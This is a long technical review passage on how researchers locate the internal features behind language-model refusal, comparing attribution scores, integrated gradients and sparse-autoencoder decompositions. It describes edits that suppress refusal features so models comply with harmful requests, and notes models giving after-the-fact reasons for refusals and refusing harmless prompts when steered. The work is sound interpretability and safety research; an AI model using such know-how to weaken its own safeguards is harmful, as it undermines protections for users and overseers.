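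A made-up example with three features shows how much the scores can disagree. The patch copies each feature's value from a refused prompt into an answered one.

| Feature | Value when answered | Value when refused | Slope | Activation difference | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 0.3 | 5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0 | 10 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |

A has the largest slope, C the largest activation difference and B the largest attribution. If the prompts are about opening locks, A could be a feature for infectious disease. Activating it would quickly raise $R$, but it is off in both prompts, so it did not contribute to this refusal. C could be a feature for a word that appears only in the refused prompt and hardly affects the outcome. B changes less than C and has a smaller slope than A, but it is the only one with a substantial estimated effect.

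Dupre la Tour and Mossing describe the slope as showing what could cause a reply, and attribution as showing what did cause it. The slope is suited to finding features to steer with, including on prompts the model answers but nearly refuses. Attribution is suited to explaining a refusal that has already happened, so they suggest computing it on replies the model itself produced rather than on text someone else wrote.

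What a feature "did cause" depends on the comparison value $a_i^*$. As with exact patching, a feature that is equally active in both prompts gets zero attribution when the patch copies its activation from one prompt to the other, but it can get a large attribution when $a_i^* = 0$.

### From attention heads to SAE features

Nanda proposed the method in *Attribution Patching* to speed up patching of a model's own components, such as attention heads. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL takes 120,000 runs, and Nanda estimated that attribution is about 30,000 times faster. Nanda presented it as a way to generate hypotheses for more rigorous tests.

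Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the scores to the connections between components. Averaged over three tasks, the scores were better than a method based on exact patching at recovering the connections that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Such scores can evidently be useful for deciding what to test, even though they were often poor estimates of the exact effects. On one task they explained only 27% of the variance in those effects, and Syed and colleagues concluded that they were about twice as large as they should have been.

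Marks and colleagues applied attribution to SAE features and also scored the reconstruction error $\varepsilon$, which may hold part of the refusal signal. The linear estimate for replacing the whole vector $x$ splits exactly into a part for the features and a part for the error:

$$\nabla_x R \cdot (x^* - x) = \sum_i (d_i \cdot \nabla_x R)(a_i^* - a_i) \;+\; \nabla_x R \cdot (\varepsilon^* - \varepsilon)$$

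If the last term is large, much of the estimated effect comes from something the SAE failed to capture, so a ranking of the SAE's features will miss that part.

The linear estimate is often much better for single SAE features than for larger parts of the model. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared estimates with exact patches for about 2,500 features at each of two layers of GPT-2 Small, on a task where the model must supply the right name, and found correlations of 0.9999 and 0.9996. For patches to the whole residual stream, typical errors were 42% in GPT-2 Small and 45% in Pythia-410M. Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation works best when the patch is small relative to the rest of the residual stream, and one feature is usually a small part of it.

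Marks and colleagues also found that the estimates for SAE features were generally accurate on verb agreement, but too low in the earliest layers. Neither test involved refusal. A feature with a strong effect on refusal may need a larger step, and the measure of refusal may change less evenly over that step.

### When the linear estimate fails

A linear estimate of a feature's effect can be wrong when the slope changes as the feature is removed. Suppose the probability of refusal is $R = \sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is a sum of contributions from many features. On some prompt, $s = 6$ and one feature contributes 8 to the sum. Removing that feature lowers $s$ to $-2$ and $R$ from 0.998 to 0.119, a drop of 0.88. But the sigmoid is almost flat at $s = 6$, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the drop is only $8 \times 0.0025 = 0.02$. A ranking by attribution could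 therefore leave out a feature that determines whether the model refuses.

The estimate can also be too large. At $s = 0$ the slope is 0.25, so the estimated drop for the same removal is 2, which is impossible for a probability. The true drop is 0.5.

Measuring refusal by its log-odds removes the problem in this example, because the log-odds are $s$ itself and the estimate is exactly 8. It does not help with flat regions inside the model. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) found that many important components in Pythia-12B had low scores, and traced many of these cases to attention. When a head gives nearly all its weight to one token, a small change hardly affects it, but a larger one may redirect it completely.

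Integrated gradients repair this by averaging the slope over the whole path of the patch. In the version Marks and colleagues use, with $x^*$ as the patched vector,

$$\text{IG}_i = (a_i^* - a_i)\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} d_i \cdot \nabla_x R\!\left(x^* + \tfrac{k}{N}(x - x^*)\right)$$

This is ordinary integration, in which the average slope between two points, multiplied by the distance between them, gives the total change. In the sigmoid example, ten evenly spaced points from $s = -2$ to $s = 5.2$ give an estimated drop of 0.91, close to the true 0.88. Marks and colleagues use ten points for real models, as do Yeo and colleagues. Yeo and colleagues measure refusal as a difference between two token probabilities, so their measure has flat regions like the sigmoid's.

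The repair needs a gradient at every point on the path, so it takes roughly ten times as much computation. Researchers can save time by moving all the features of a layer along the path together. With enough points, the scores for the features and the error then add up to the effect of changing everything at once. Each feature's score is a share of this joint effect and may differ from the effect of patching that feature alone.

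Zhang and Wang instead correct the linear estimate with a term for curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. For a step $\delta$ and a matrix $H$ of second derivatives, the term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^\top H \delta$. Adding this term reduced the average error for the GPT-2 features by 81% at one layer and 86% at the other. In the sigmoid example, it raises the estimated drop only from 0.02 to 0.10, because the step is too long for one correction to be accurate.

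The term is more useful there as a warning. It is four times the size of the linear estimate, and Zhang and Wang take a ratio near 1 to mean that the error may be as large as the estimate. For long steps, they divide the path and correct each part separately.

Kramár and colleagues found that an important component can also get a low score when its effects along different routes have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Suppose a feature's direct effect on refusal is 5 and its indirect effect through later layers is $-4.5$, so the total is 0.5. A 10% error in the indirect part turns $-4.5$ into $-4.95$, and the estimated total falls to 0.05. To address this, they recompute the gradient many times, blocking one layer's contribution each time, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores.

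Scores can also cancel across prompts, when a feature raises refusal on some and lowers it on others. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by taking absolute values before averaging. Marks and colleagues average the signed scores, which suits finding features that act in the same direction on every prompt.

Some measures have a gradient of zero before any edit, so every feature gets a score of zero. Syed and colleagues give the example of KL divergence, which measures how far the edited model's predictions have moved from the original ones. It starts at its minimum of zero, so its gradient there is also zero.

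Thresholds in an SAE cause a related problem when $R$ is the activation of a feature in a later layer. Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, examined SAEs that keep a fixed number of the highest-scoring features at each token and set the rest to zero. Across five pairs of SAEs on small Pythia models, zeroing one feature changed which features the next SAE kept in 74 to 89% of cases. The usual attribution holds the original selection fixed, so it predicts no change for a feature that switches on.

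Li estimated the new encoder scores and selected features again, which reduced the median error in the predicted activations on one pair from 0.739 to 0.121 of the true change. But when Li wrote the corrected activations back into the model, they predicted its choice of verb form less accurately than the uncorrected ones did. The features that switched on and off added up to a larger change than the one that occurred in the model. Some of the jumps in feature activation therefore come from the SAE rather than the model, which is a reason to measure refusal in the model's output where possible.

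Exact patching is still necessary after any of these repairs. Kramár and colleagues patch components one at a time, starting with the largest absolute scores. This takes one run per component and removes those whose scores were too high. It cannot recover important components near the bottom of the ranking, so they also patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large a missed effect could be.

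### Comparisons of the scoring rules

Dupre la Tour and Mossing's study at OpenAI, published in December 2025, compared attribution with activation differences for misaligned replies rather than refusals. The team started with a model fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information, which had also begun to misbehave more broadly. They sampled 35 pairs of replies, each pair from a single prompt, with one reply misaligned and the other acceptable. A second experiment used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have.

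Their score estimates the effect of replacing the component of $x$ along $d_i$ with its average over many prompts. If $\bar{x}$ is the average activation and $L$ is the loss on a reply (low when the model finds the reply likely), the attribution at one token is

$$\delta_i = -(d_i \cdot \nabla_x L)\,\big((x - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

They average this over the prompt's tokens and subtract the acceptable reply's score from the misaligned reply's score. Because the two replies share a prompt, $x$ is the same for both and only the gradients differ. If $L$ is the negative log-probability of the whole reply, the subtraction is equivalent to using $R = \log P(\text{misaligned}) - \log P(\text{acceptable})$. Differences in topic between prompts cannot affect this score. The same design would work for refusal on prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes answers.

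The formula uses the projection on $d_i$ and leaves out the encoder, so an inactive feature can still get a score.

In both experiments, the team took the 100 features with the largest attribution differences and steered with each one separately. They compared these with the 100 features whose activations differed most between the misaligned model and a separate, well-behaved one. More of the features chosen by attribution could push a model towards or away from the bad behaviour, and their average effect was larger.

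The same feature ranked highest in both experiments. It was related to provocative, over-the-top language, and it steered towards either behaviour more strongly than any other tested feature. This is good evidence that attribution works as a filter, but weaker evidence that the features caused the original replies, because steering tests what a feature could do. The experiments also compared activations between two models, whereas studies of refusal usually compare two sets of prompts.

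Yeo and colleagues compared four rules for selecting refusal features in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B: cosine similarity to the refusal direction, activation difference, attribution with integrated gradients, and a combined rule that keeps the features closest to the refusal direction in each layer and ranks those by attribution. For each rule, they edited the selected features on 300 harmful requests and had a classifier judge whether the model complied.

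The combined rule selected features that clearly affected refusal in both models. Cosine alone worked on Llama but not on Gemma, probably because it favoured features near the layer that the refusal direction came from. Attribution alone mostly did poorly, which Yeo and colleagues explain by its dependence on the first token of the reply. Restricting the candidates by cosine before applying attribution removes features that affect that token for reasons unrelated to refusal.

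They also measured side effects. The table gives the loss (lower is better) on ordinary text from the Pile, a large text collection, and the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Selection rule | Text loss, Gemma | Text loss, Llama | GSM8K, Gemma | GSM8K, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.85 | 1.84 | 62.2 | 83.7 |
| Cosine | 2.94 | 1.99 | 57.6 | 84.3 |
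| Activation difference | 4.32 | 2.00 | 23.2 | 82.8 |
| Attribution | 2.92 | 1.98 | 60.0 | 85.5 |
| Cosine, then attribution | 2.89 | 1.96 | 60.1 | 84.2 |

Patching the features selected by activation difference lowered Gemma's mathematics accuracy by 39 percentage points, by far the largest drop for any scoring rule, so any change in Gemma's refusals under this rule may only reflect general disruption. On Llama, the same rule lowered accuracy by less than 1 point.

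Yeo and colleagues write that the combined rule lost the least accuracy everywhere except on Llama's science questions. But in their figures for mathematics and science questions on both models, plain attribution lost less accuracy in three of the four comparisons. This is weak evidence for plain attribution, since editing features that have little to do with refusal may leave both mathematical accuracy and refusal intact.

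The comparison also favours features related to the refusal direction. Yeo and colleagues treat removing that direction as the upper limit of what a set of features could achieve. Attribution needs two inputs of similar length, and to avoid finding such pairs, they compared each harmful prompt with the same prompt after removing the direction. Even the rule they call plain attribution therefore ranks features by how well they account for the refusal direction's effect. A feature that causes refusal in another way could get a low score from every rule except activation difference.

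## What named features explain that a single refusal direction does not

The refusal direction can show that a model is about to refuse, but not what in the request led it there. A feature with a name such as "theft" adds a claim about the cause that experiments can test. If the model refuses a question about opening a locked car because it detected theft, removing the theft feature should weaken this refusal without affecting a refusal about poisons. Adding the feature to a harmless question about cars should bring the model closer to refusing than adding it to a question about yoga. Any reason the model gives for refusing should mention stealing and not injury. From the refusal direction alone, we can predict only that the model is more likely to refuse when more of the direction is present, whatever the request.

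A feature's name is also a hypothesis, because later layers may use the feature for something other than what its activating texts suggest. So a failed prediction can mean that the model refused for another reason or that the feature has the wrong name.

### Three harmless requests

Lee, Breck and Arditi tested this idea on a small scale in a study that grew out of a two-week research sprint. They wrote three harmless requests that they hoped the chat version of Gemma-2-2B would come close to refusing. The requests were for a strategy for hugging a person, instructions for running a lab experiment on a new bacterium, and a way to get a client to transfer payment for a service. The model answered all three.

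For each request, they ranked the features at layer 5 by the slope of the refusal projection at layer 15, summed over the prompt's tokens. They then added top-ranked features one at a time, usually at the highest activation recorded for that feature, and read the replies. For comparison, they also added the refusal direction, at a strength close to the maximum activations of other features in the layer. The model refused in every case they report, but for different reasons.

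| Request | Direction added | Reason given in the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging | Sexual content | It would mean producing sexually explicit material |
| Hugging | Sexual violence | The hug would harm someone |
| Hugging | Domination | Hugging someone without consent is assault |
| Hugging | Refusal direction | Hugs need mutual consent, and cultures differ |
| Lab experiment | Death | Mishandled bacteria can cause infections and death |
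| Lab experiment | Infectious disease | The bacterium may be a dangerous pathogen |
| Lab experiment | Apocalypse | Creating a deadly pathogen would be bioterrorism |
| Lab experiment | Refusal direction | Many bacteria cause serious illness |
| Payment | Scam | Scamming people is illegal |
| Payment | Hiding | Concealing where money came from is often illegal |
| Payment | Fake | Defrauding people is illegal |
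| Payment | Refusal direction | Pressuring someone to pay may be fraud or extortion |

The apocalypse feature needed 1.5 times its recorded maximum. The feature names are short summaries of machine-written labels, and some match those labels poorly. For example, the published label of the "death" feature is about protests and law enforcement.

Some of these contrasts are striking. With the hiding feature added, the model treated the third request as a request to hide money, though nothing in it concerned hiding money. The first request did not mention sex, either. Other contrasts are weak. The death feature and the refusal direction produced nearly the same warning about bacteria, and the replies mentioned consent with both the domination feature and the refusal direction. A model pushed to refuse will evidently find some plausible reason in the request, so part of the match between feature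 and reason would occur anyway. A blind test, in which readers match each reply to a feature without knowing which one was added, would measure the rest.

Lee, Breck and Arditi report each feature only on the request for which it ranked highly, so the study does not test whether the scam feature would also make the model refuse to discuss hugging. If it did, and the model cited fraud, the feature would look more like a general trigger for refusal that also adds its own topic to the explanation. If it had little effect, that would support the claim that the model refuses when "payment" and "scam" occur together.

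The ranking produced 15 top features, five for each request, and the study reports replies for nine of them. The other six include features for pursuing, military attack and medicine, and two that the team could not summarize in a phrase. One of these two has a label about complex causes and effects. A reader of its activating texts suggested that it responds to complicated processes that end in disaster, which would help explain its high slope on the lab request.

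Features at the other end of the ranking have strongly negative slopes, so they lower the refusal projection when they become more active. For the hugging request, four of the five most negative features fit an innocent reading of a hug: social gestures, farewells, receiving visitors and greetings. The fifth is for software notifications. Lee, Breck and Arditi conclude that the positive features reflect a harmful interpretation of the request and the negative ones a harmless interpretation. This explains more than the refusal direction can, because it suggests that refusal depends on the balance between two readings of the request. But the evidence for the negative features consists only of slopes and labels, and includes no replies from the model.

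They also measured the effect on the hugging request. Adding any of the top three features raised the refusal projection substantially, with a peak at strengths of about 10 to 30, around these features' maximum activations. Random features raised it less, as expected, since the features were ranked by their estimated influence on this projection. The selected features also have names that make sense for the request, which is more surprising because the calculation doesn't use the names.

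The study has considerable limits, and the researchers state most of them. The choice of layer was arbitrary, and summing slopes over the whole prompt may hide which word mattered. The researchers wrote the three prompts by hand, and one of them told a reader who asked about selection that the prompts were "very cherry-picked". According to that researcher, the method works on prompts that a small conceptual nudge can push into refusal, though even there it is sensitive to phrasing. On other prompts, it does not give very interpretable features.

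That last restriction matters most for explaining refusals, because developers mainly want to understand refusals of harmful requests, which are often far from the border. Lee, Breck and Arditi expect the slope to carry little signal on such requests, because the refusal projection is already saturated. Their experiments also start from requests that the model answers, so they show which concepts could make the model refuse, but not which concepts caused any refusal that occurred without an edit.

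### Reasons given after the fact

The replies in the table are persuasive partly because they read like explanations. A reader of the study objected that a model's refusal seems to be fixed before it generates the justification. The reader cited the absurd reasons a model gave for not explaining how to make a teddy bear, after researchers had edited its activations to make it refuse. On this view, the slopes are direct evidence of what caused a refusal, and its text is circumstantial evidence at best.

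Arditi agreed that models often rationalize their refusals and that the reasons they state are often unrelated to the real cause, but replied that in these experiments the reasons matched the features the team had added. This reply is somewhat persuasive because the experimenter knows what changed between the two runs. If a model answers a question about payment, but refuses because "scams are illegal" after the experimenter adds a scam feature, the feature caused both the refusal and the mention of scams.

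Adding the feature could cause the refusal and the language about fraud separately, so the model did not necessarily refuse because it classified the request as a scam. The addition could raise the refusal projection simply because it is a large, unusual change to the activations. The feature could also make words about fraud more likely, and the model would then use them to explain a refusal it had already begun. Adding the feature only on the prompt does not rule this out.

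To separate the routes, a researcher could make the model refuse by adding the refusal direction while also adding a feature for a harmless topic, such as gardening. If the refusal then cited the dangers of gardening, the stated reason would follow whatever topic was active, whether or not that topic had any part in the decision. If the refusal gave the usual reasons instead, the match between features and reasons in the table would be better evidence about the cause.

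### Taking a refusal vector apart

Lee, Breck and Arditi looked for features in earlier layers that influence the refusal direction. Another approach is to break the refusal direction itself into features. If it were mostly "violence" plus "illegal acts" plus "apology", the names would show what was captured by subtracting the model's activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones.

Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) show in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* that running a direction through an SAE as if it were an activation, then reading off the active features, gives misleading results. For Gemma 2 2B, they built a vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts. The SAE's most active feature on this vector had a value of 95.04. On a vector of zeros, the same feature had a value of 89.06, and four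 of the top five features were the same. Most of the apparent decomposition came from the encoder's bias, a constant that the encoder adds whatever the input.

All activations in a layer share some components regardless of the prompt, and the encoder's bias cancels them. Subtracting one average activation from another removes these components, so the bias has nothing to cancel and activates features on its own. Lengthening the resulting vector does not solve this problem because it does not restore the shared components.

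The other problem is that an SAE cannot output negative coefficients. The difference between two groups of prompts needs them for features that are less active on the first group. Of the features active on either group of corrigibility prompts, 51.2% were more active on the negative group, and direct decomposition gives all of these a value of zero. It can also activate a false feature in their place. One feature that was active on the negative prompts had a decoder vector nearly opposite to that of a second feature (cosine $-0.82$). Direct decomposition activated the second feature, though it was rarely active on either group of prompts. A refusal vector would probably have the same problem, since features for greetings or ordinary social life should be more active on harmless prompts.

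Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the activations first and subtracting afterwards. The algebra is simple. Let $v$ be the refusal direction, and let bars with a plus or minus stand for averages over harmful and harmless prompts at the layer and token where $v$ was measured. Each activation is a sum of features, a constant bias and an error, so

$$v = \bar{x}^{+} - \bar{x}^{-} = \sum_i \left(\bar{f}_i^{\,+} - \bar{f}_i^{\,-}\right) d_i \;+\; \left(\bar{\varepsilon}^{\,+} - \bar{\varepsilon}^{\,-}\right)$$

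The decoder's bias cancels. If a greeting feature averages 5 on harmless prompts and 1 on harmful ones, its coefficient is $1 - 5 = -4$. The coefficients are the same activation differences as in the earlier ranking methods, if the activations are averaged at this one token. An error term from both groups remains, and it may be large for refusal.

This decomposition is exact, but it may have many terms, and a feature with a large coefficient may contribute little to the effect of adding $v$. Attribution, here the coefficient times the feature's slope, is a better guide to a feature's contribution than the coefficient alone.

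Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, trained a small SAE on activation differences instead of using a general-purpose SAE. They paired each activation from an unsafe reply with the most similar activation from a safe reply and took the difference. The SAE's decoder has no bias, so every reconstruction is a sum of decoder vectors. To name each vector, they steered the model with it and had another model describe how the replies changed. They kept a vector only if its description matched its effects on new instructions.

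The vector for "unsafe" contained components related to rejecting a request, and removing them changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way. A vector meant to capture harm therefore also captures some refusal, much as the refusal direction may also capture harm. Perhaps this happens because a chat model prepares to refuse while it processes harmful text. The names in this study have an advantage over ordinary labels because they describe how a vector changes the replies. But the filter discards vectors without a clear description, which is partly why the remaining ones look tidy.

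A decomposition can also succeed without explaining why the model refuses. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* breaks up a direction for knowledge abstention near the end of Qwen3-1.7B into features for apology, official-sounding language, hedging and the opening words of a refusal. These features all concern how the model declines rather than what it fails to know. Adding only the feature for the opening words made a refusal opening the most likely start on all 30 questions tested. But only about a third of the replies that began this way under the study's edits went on to be refusals, and forcing the same opening words without changing the activations gave the same proportion.

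The choice of layer may explain much of the contrast with Lee, Breck and Arditi, who found topics such as fraud and disease at layer 5. Near the output, the model has to choose words, so a direction measured there may mostly reflect wording. This is only a plausible explanation, because the two studies also differ in model and type of refusal. Joad and colleagues use SAE features to separate what categories of refusal share from what is specific to each.

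In *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), a refusal vector for Llama 3.2 3B kept nearly all of its measured effect with only 9 of its 3,072 coordinates. Vectors made by different methods also shared many of their most important coordinates, which is evidence that the methods find related mechanisms. But a coordinate of the residual stream has no readable meaning of its own, so we cannot tell from these nine which property of a request matters for refusal.

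The case for building such an explanation from decoder vectors goes back to 2023, when Cunningham and colleagues found that changing the name a model predicted took fewer patches with SAE features than with principal components. An autoencoder trained without the sparsity penalty had no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. When the penalty was too strong, however, the SAE reconstructed the activations less accurately, and patching could not bring the predictions as close to the target.

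This early result was important, but it concerned names rather than refusal, and principal components are a modest baseline. A researcher with labelled prompts can build a direction for the behaviour itself, which is a much stronger baseline.

### Explanation and control

Many studies judge a feature by how well it steers the model, but a feature can pass or fail that test for reasons that have little to do with whether it explains a refusal. To explain a refusal, a feature has to respond to the relevant property of the request and affect the decision. Control also requires the feature to change the behaviour reliably, at a strength chosen in advance, without damaging anything else.

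The damage can be severe. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues looked for features that were active while Phi-3 Mini refused one typical harmful request, and found fewer than 100 that were active on at least two tokens. They amplified candidates on 250 prompts, picked the one that raised refusal most consistently, and clamped it to 10 or 12. The table's refusal columns give percentages for prompts from WildGuard, a safety test set that includes many prompts written to confuse models. The last two columns give percentage accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

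| Setting | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |

The feature was effective at stopping harmful responses. At the higher setting, it also cut the average success rate of attacks spread over several turns of conversation from 56% to 33%. But at that setting the model refused two thirds of the harmless prompts and scored little above the 25% expected from guessing on MMLU's four-option questions. The team found no refusals among the test answers, so accuracy fell because the model answered more questions incorrectly. On MMLU, it also became much more likely to pick option C.

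O'Brien and colleagues found that amplifying a feature for Western philosophy also lowered accuracy, in some cases by more than amplifying the refusal feature did. They conclude that the losses are probably a limitation of feature steering in general, which is a simpler explanation than the other possibility they raise, that refusal is entangled with general ability. Clamping also acts at tokens where the feature would normally be off, so the resulting damage is weak evidence about whether the feature contributes to ordinary refusals, though it is a good reason not to deploy the method. The trade-off also appeared in Llama 3.1 8B, where refusal of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 60% to 80% while MMLU accuracy fell from 68% to 59%.

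Simpler methods control models better than sparse autoencoder features do, even when the score penalizes damage to the replies. *AxBench* compares ways of making two Gemma 2 models bring a given concept into their replies, with 500 concepts for each of four layers. A judge rates each reply from 0 to 2 on expressing the concept, on following the instruction and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. A separate test measures how well each method detects a concept in text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

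| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

The last two rows are the most informative for attribution. When the researchers used labelled examples to choose the feature that best detected each concept, detection rose almost to the level of the other methods. Poor labels were therefore a large part of the problem, as suspected in the benchmark paper. Steering did not improve, so a feature that reliably tracks a concept in text may still be a poor way to make the model write about it.

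Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, dispute part of this result. They matched features in Gemma-2-9B to the topic tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches. On several of the sites, these features steered about as well as LoRA, but overall they steered less well than prompting. Removing a filter for how strongly a feature affects the output made little difference, so features selected mainly for tracking a topic also tended to steer towards it. However, they tested only their best matches, whereas AxBench sampled concepts from a public list. Together, the results suggest that some features are good for both tracking a topic and steering towards it, but that a typical feature with a typical label is not.

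The comparison with difference in means also weakens the case for SAEs less in explanation than in control, because difference in means needs examples of a concept someone has already thought of. A researcher who wants to know why a model refused a question about hugging may not know which concepts to try, and an SAE supplies thousands of candidates in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model, unsuited to products but useful in research for checking whether a feature's label is right.

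A feature can also control refusal without explaining much about it. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* selected, from the features active during a refusal, the one that steered Qwen3 models towards refusal most effectively. On XSTest, which contains harmful prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful, steering Qwen3-4B with this feature raised the refusal rate from 69% to 95% for harmful prompts and from 3% to 52% for harmless ones. On WildGuard, the rate rose by 14 percentage points for harmful prompts and 26 for harmless ones.

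As the strength grew, refusals of harmful prompts rose to a peak and then fell almost to zero. The researchers attribute the fall to disruption of the model's reasoning. They measured refusal by checking for stock phrases, so nonsense counted as compliance.

A feature that makes the model refuse harmful and harmless requests alike has much the same limitation as the refusal direction. Labelling it "refusal" doesn't explain why the model refuses one request and not another. Searching the tokens of a refusal rather than the tokens of the request favours such features. The feature in Phi-3 Mini came from the same kind of search.

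*The Culture Within* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which features predict behavior but give little control over it. It studies when models resist a stated cultural norm that contradicts what they have learned about a country. In a Qwen model, a few SAE features carried most of the signal about whether the model would resist. The researchers edited a feature for resisting, a feature for complying and a random feature on 200 examples while the model wrote its answers. The features predicted the response far better than they controlled it. They may only reflect a decision made elsewhere, or several features may carry the same decision, so changing one has little effect.

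## Features for harm, for refusing and for the manner of refusing

A feature that makes a model refuse may detect something harmful in the request, or it may carry out an earlier decision to refuse. Researchers can tell these roles apart by patching one group of features and measuring the other. If harm features activate refusal features, suppressing the harm features should make the refusal features later in the model less active. Other features may change only the stated reason for a refusal, or its wording.

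### From harm features to refusal features

Yeo and colleagues sorted features into two groups, harm and refusal, without relying on the features' labels. They took harmful questions from CatQA, a dataset arranged by type of harm, and kept the seven categories that the models refused more than 80% of the time, including fraud, physical harm and adult content. For each category, they used their combined rule (cosine, then attribution) to select a set of features. Seven features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B appeared in the sets for all seven categories. They treated these shared features as refusal features and the rest of each set as harm features.

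They first edited each group of features to weaken refusal while holding the other group at its original values. Editing the refusal features had the larger effect on the replies in every category. In Llama, editing the harm features this way had very little effect.

Then they edited the harm features again and let the refusal features respond. If $A$ is the activity of the refusal features at the end of the prompt, the suppression rate is

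$$\frac{A - A_{\text{edited}}}{A}$$

A rate of 0 means the edit changed nothing, and a rate of 1 means it turned off the refusal features. The team also measured the drop in the probability of "I" as the first token.

| Measure | Features edited | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression of refusal features | Harm features | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Suppression of refusal features | Random features | 0.05 | 0.19 |
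| Drop in probability of "I" | Harm features | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| Drop in probability of "I" | Random features | 0.06 | 0.04 |

Together, the two experiments support the idea that Llama's harm features affect refusal mainly through its refusal features. When the refusal features were held fixed, changing the harm features hardly affected whether Llama refused. When the refusal features were free to change, the same kind of change to the harm features halved the refusal features' activity and made a refusal less likely. Gemma seems to have a more direct route as well. Its harm features are also active on the last tokens of the prompt, where Yeo and colleagues think they may influence the reply directly.

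The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the edit took the harm features outside their natural range. A rate of 0.48 therefore doesn't mean that these features normally supply 48% of the refusal features' activity. The control also has the weakness described earlier for zeroing, because multiplying activations by a constant leaves inactive random features unchanged. The team partly compensated by using random sets 100 times as large as the harm sets. Even so, the random sets in Llama produced more than a third as much suppression as the harm features did.

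### What the overlap rule assumes

The seven categories all involve harm as well as refusal, so sorting features by overlap can misclassify them. A feature for danger or illegality in general would appear in every set and count as a refusal feature, although it describes the request rather than the refusal. This may have happened in Llama, where one of the refusal features has a machine-written label about violence and the consequences of conflict.

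The rule can also err in the other direction, because it counts a feature shared by six categories as a harm feature. Yeo and colleagues found several features that some categories shared, for ideas such as violence, legal terminology and consequences. They suggest that harm may lead to refusal through intermediate steps, first legality and then consequences. Their two groups cannot show such a chain, because every intermediate step has to go into one group or the other.

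The selection also keeps the two groups close together, because all candidates had to be near the refusal direction. This requirement would exclude the theft feature from the earlier example. The refusal features have an average cosine similarity of 0.23 with the refusal direction, and the harm features average 0.19. This closeness could also explain the suppression. If a harm feature's decoder vector overlaps with a refusal feature's encoder vector, removing the harm feature lowers the refusal feature's activation in the next layer, even if the model does no computation in between.

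### Harm and refusal at different tokens

The refusal features are most active on the chat-template tokens that follow the user's request. One reason is that all of these tokens can draw on the whole request, and the model predicts the first word of its reply from the last of them. Yeo and colleagues suggest that training also matters, because developers fine-tune the model with the template in place. When the team left out the template tokens, the refusal features became much less active. The models also refused less often, but the team attributes this to the unfamiliar format and not necessarily to the drop in feature activity.

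Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, used token position to separate harm from refusal without an overlap rule. They compared the last token of the request with the last token of the template. The most informative requests were those the model handled wrongly, either harmful ones it answered or harmless ones it refused, because harm and refusal do not coincide in them. Activations for answered harmful requests were closer to those for refused harmful requests at the last request token, but closer to those for answered harmless requests at the last template token. The activations therefore group by harm at the end of the request and by refusal at the end of the template.

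Subtracting average activations at each position gives a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction, which have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either one to a harmless request can make the model refuse, so refusals alone cannot show that the directions represent different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm and allowed only the answers "Certainly" and "No".

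| Request in question | Unedited answer | After editing harmfulness | After adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No (direction subtracted) | No |

When the model was asked whether making a bomb could cause harm, adding the refusal direction made it answer "No", apparently because "No" is also a way to refuse. If the direction represented harm, adding it should have pushed the answer towards "Certainly".

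This shows that the directions differ, but it also makes the refusal direction look shallow. In an online discussion, a reader pointed out that a model answering "No" has not declined anything. Zhao and colleagues replied that the direction may only elicit words that express refusal, and that it is an open question whether models represent declining at a higher level than those words.

The harmfulness direction needs its own check. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the last token of the request explained where prompts fell along this direction in 71 of 75 training runs. If the harmful examples tended to end in a full stop and the harmless ones in a question mark, subtracting the averages at that token would capture punctuation along with harm. The question about cakes and bombs is less affected, since a direction for punctuation should not change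 the model's answer about harm. The separation also doesn't seem to be limited to one model. *HARC* (2026) finds a similar structure in five model families, and in Llama-3.1-8B the two directions differ most in the late layers.

Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do. This fits the overlap rule, which is used to find harm features that differ by category and refusal features that do not.

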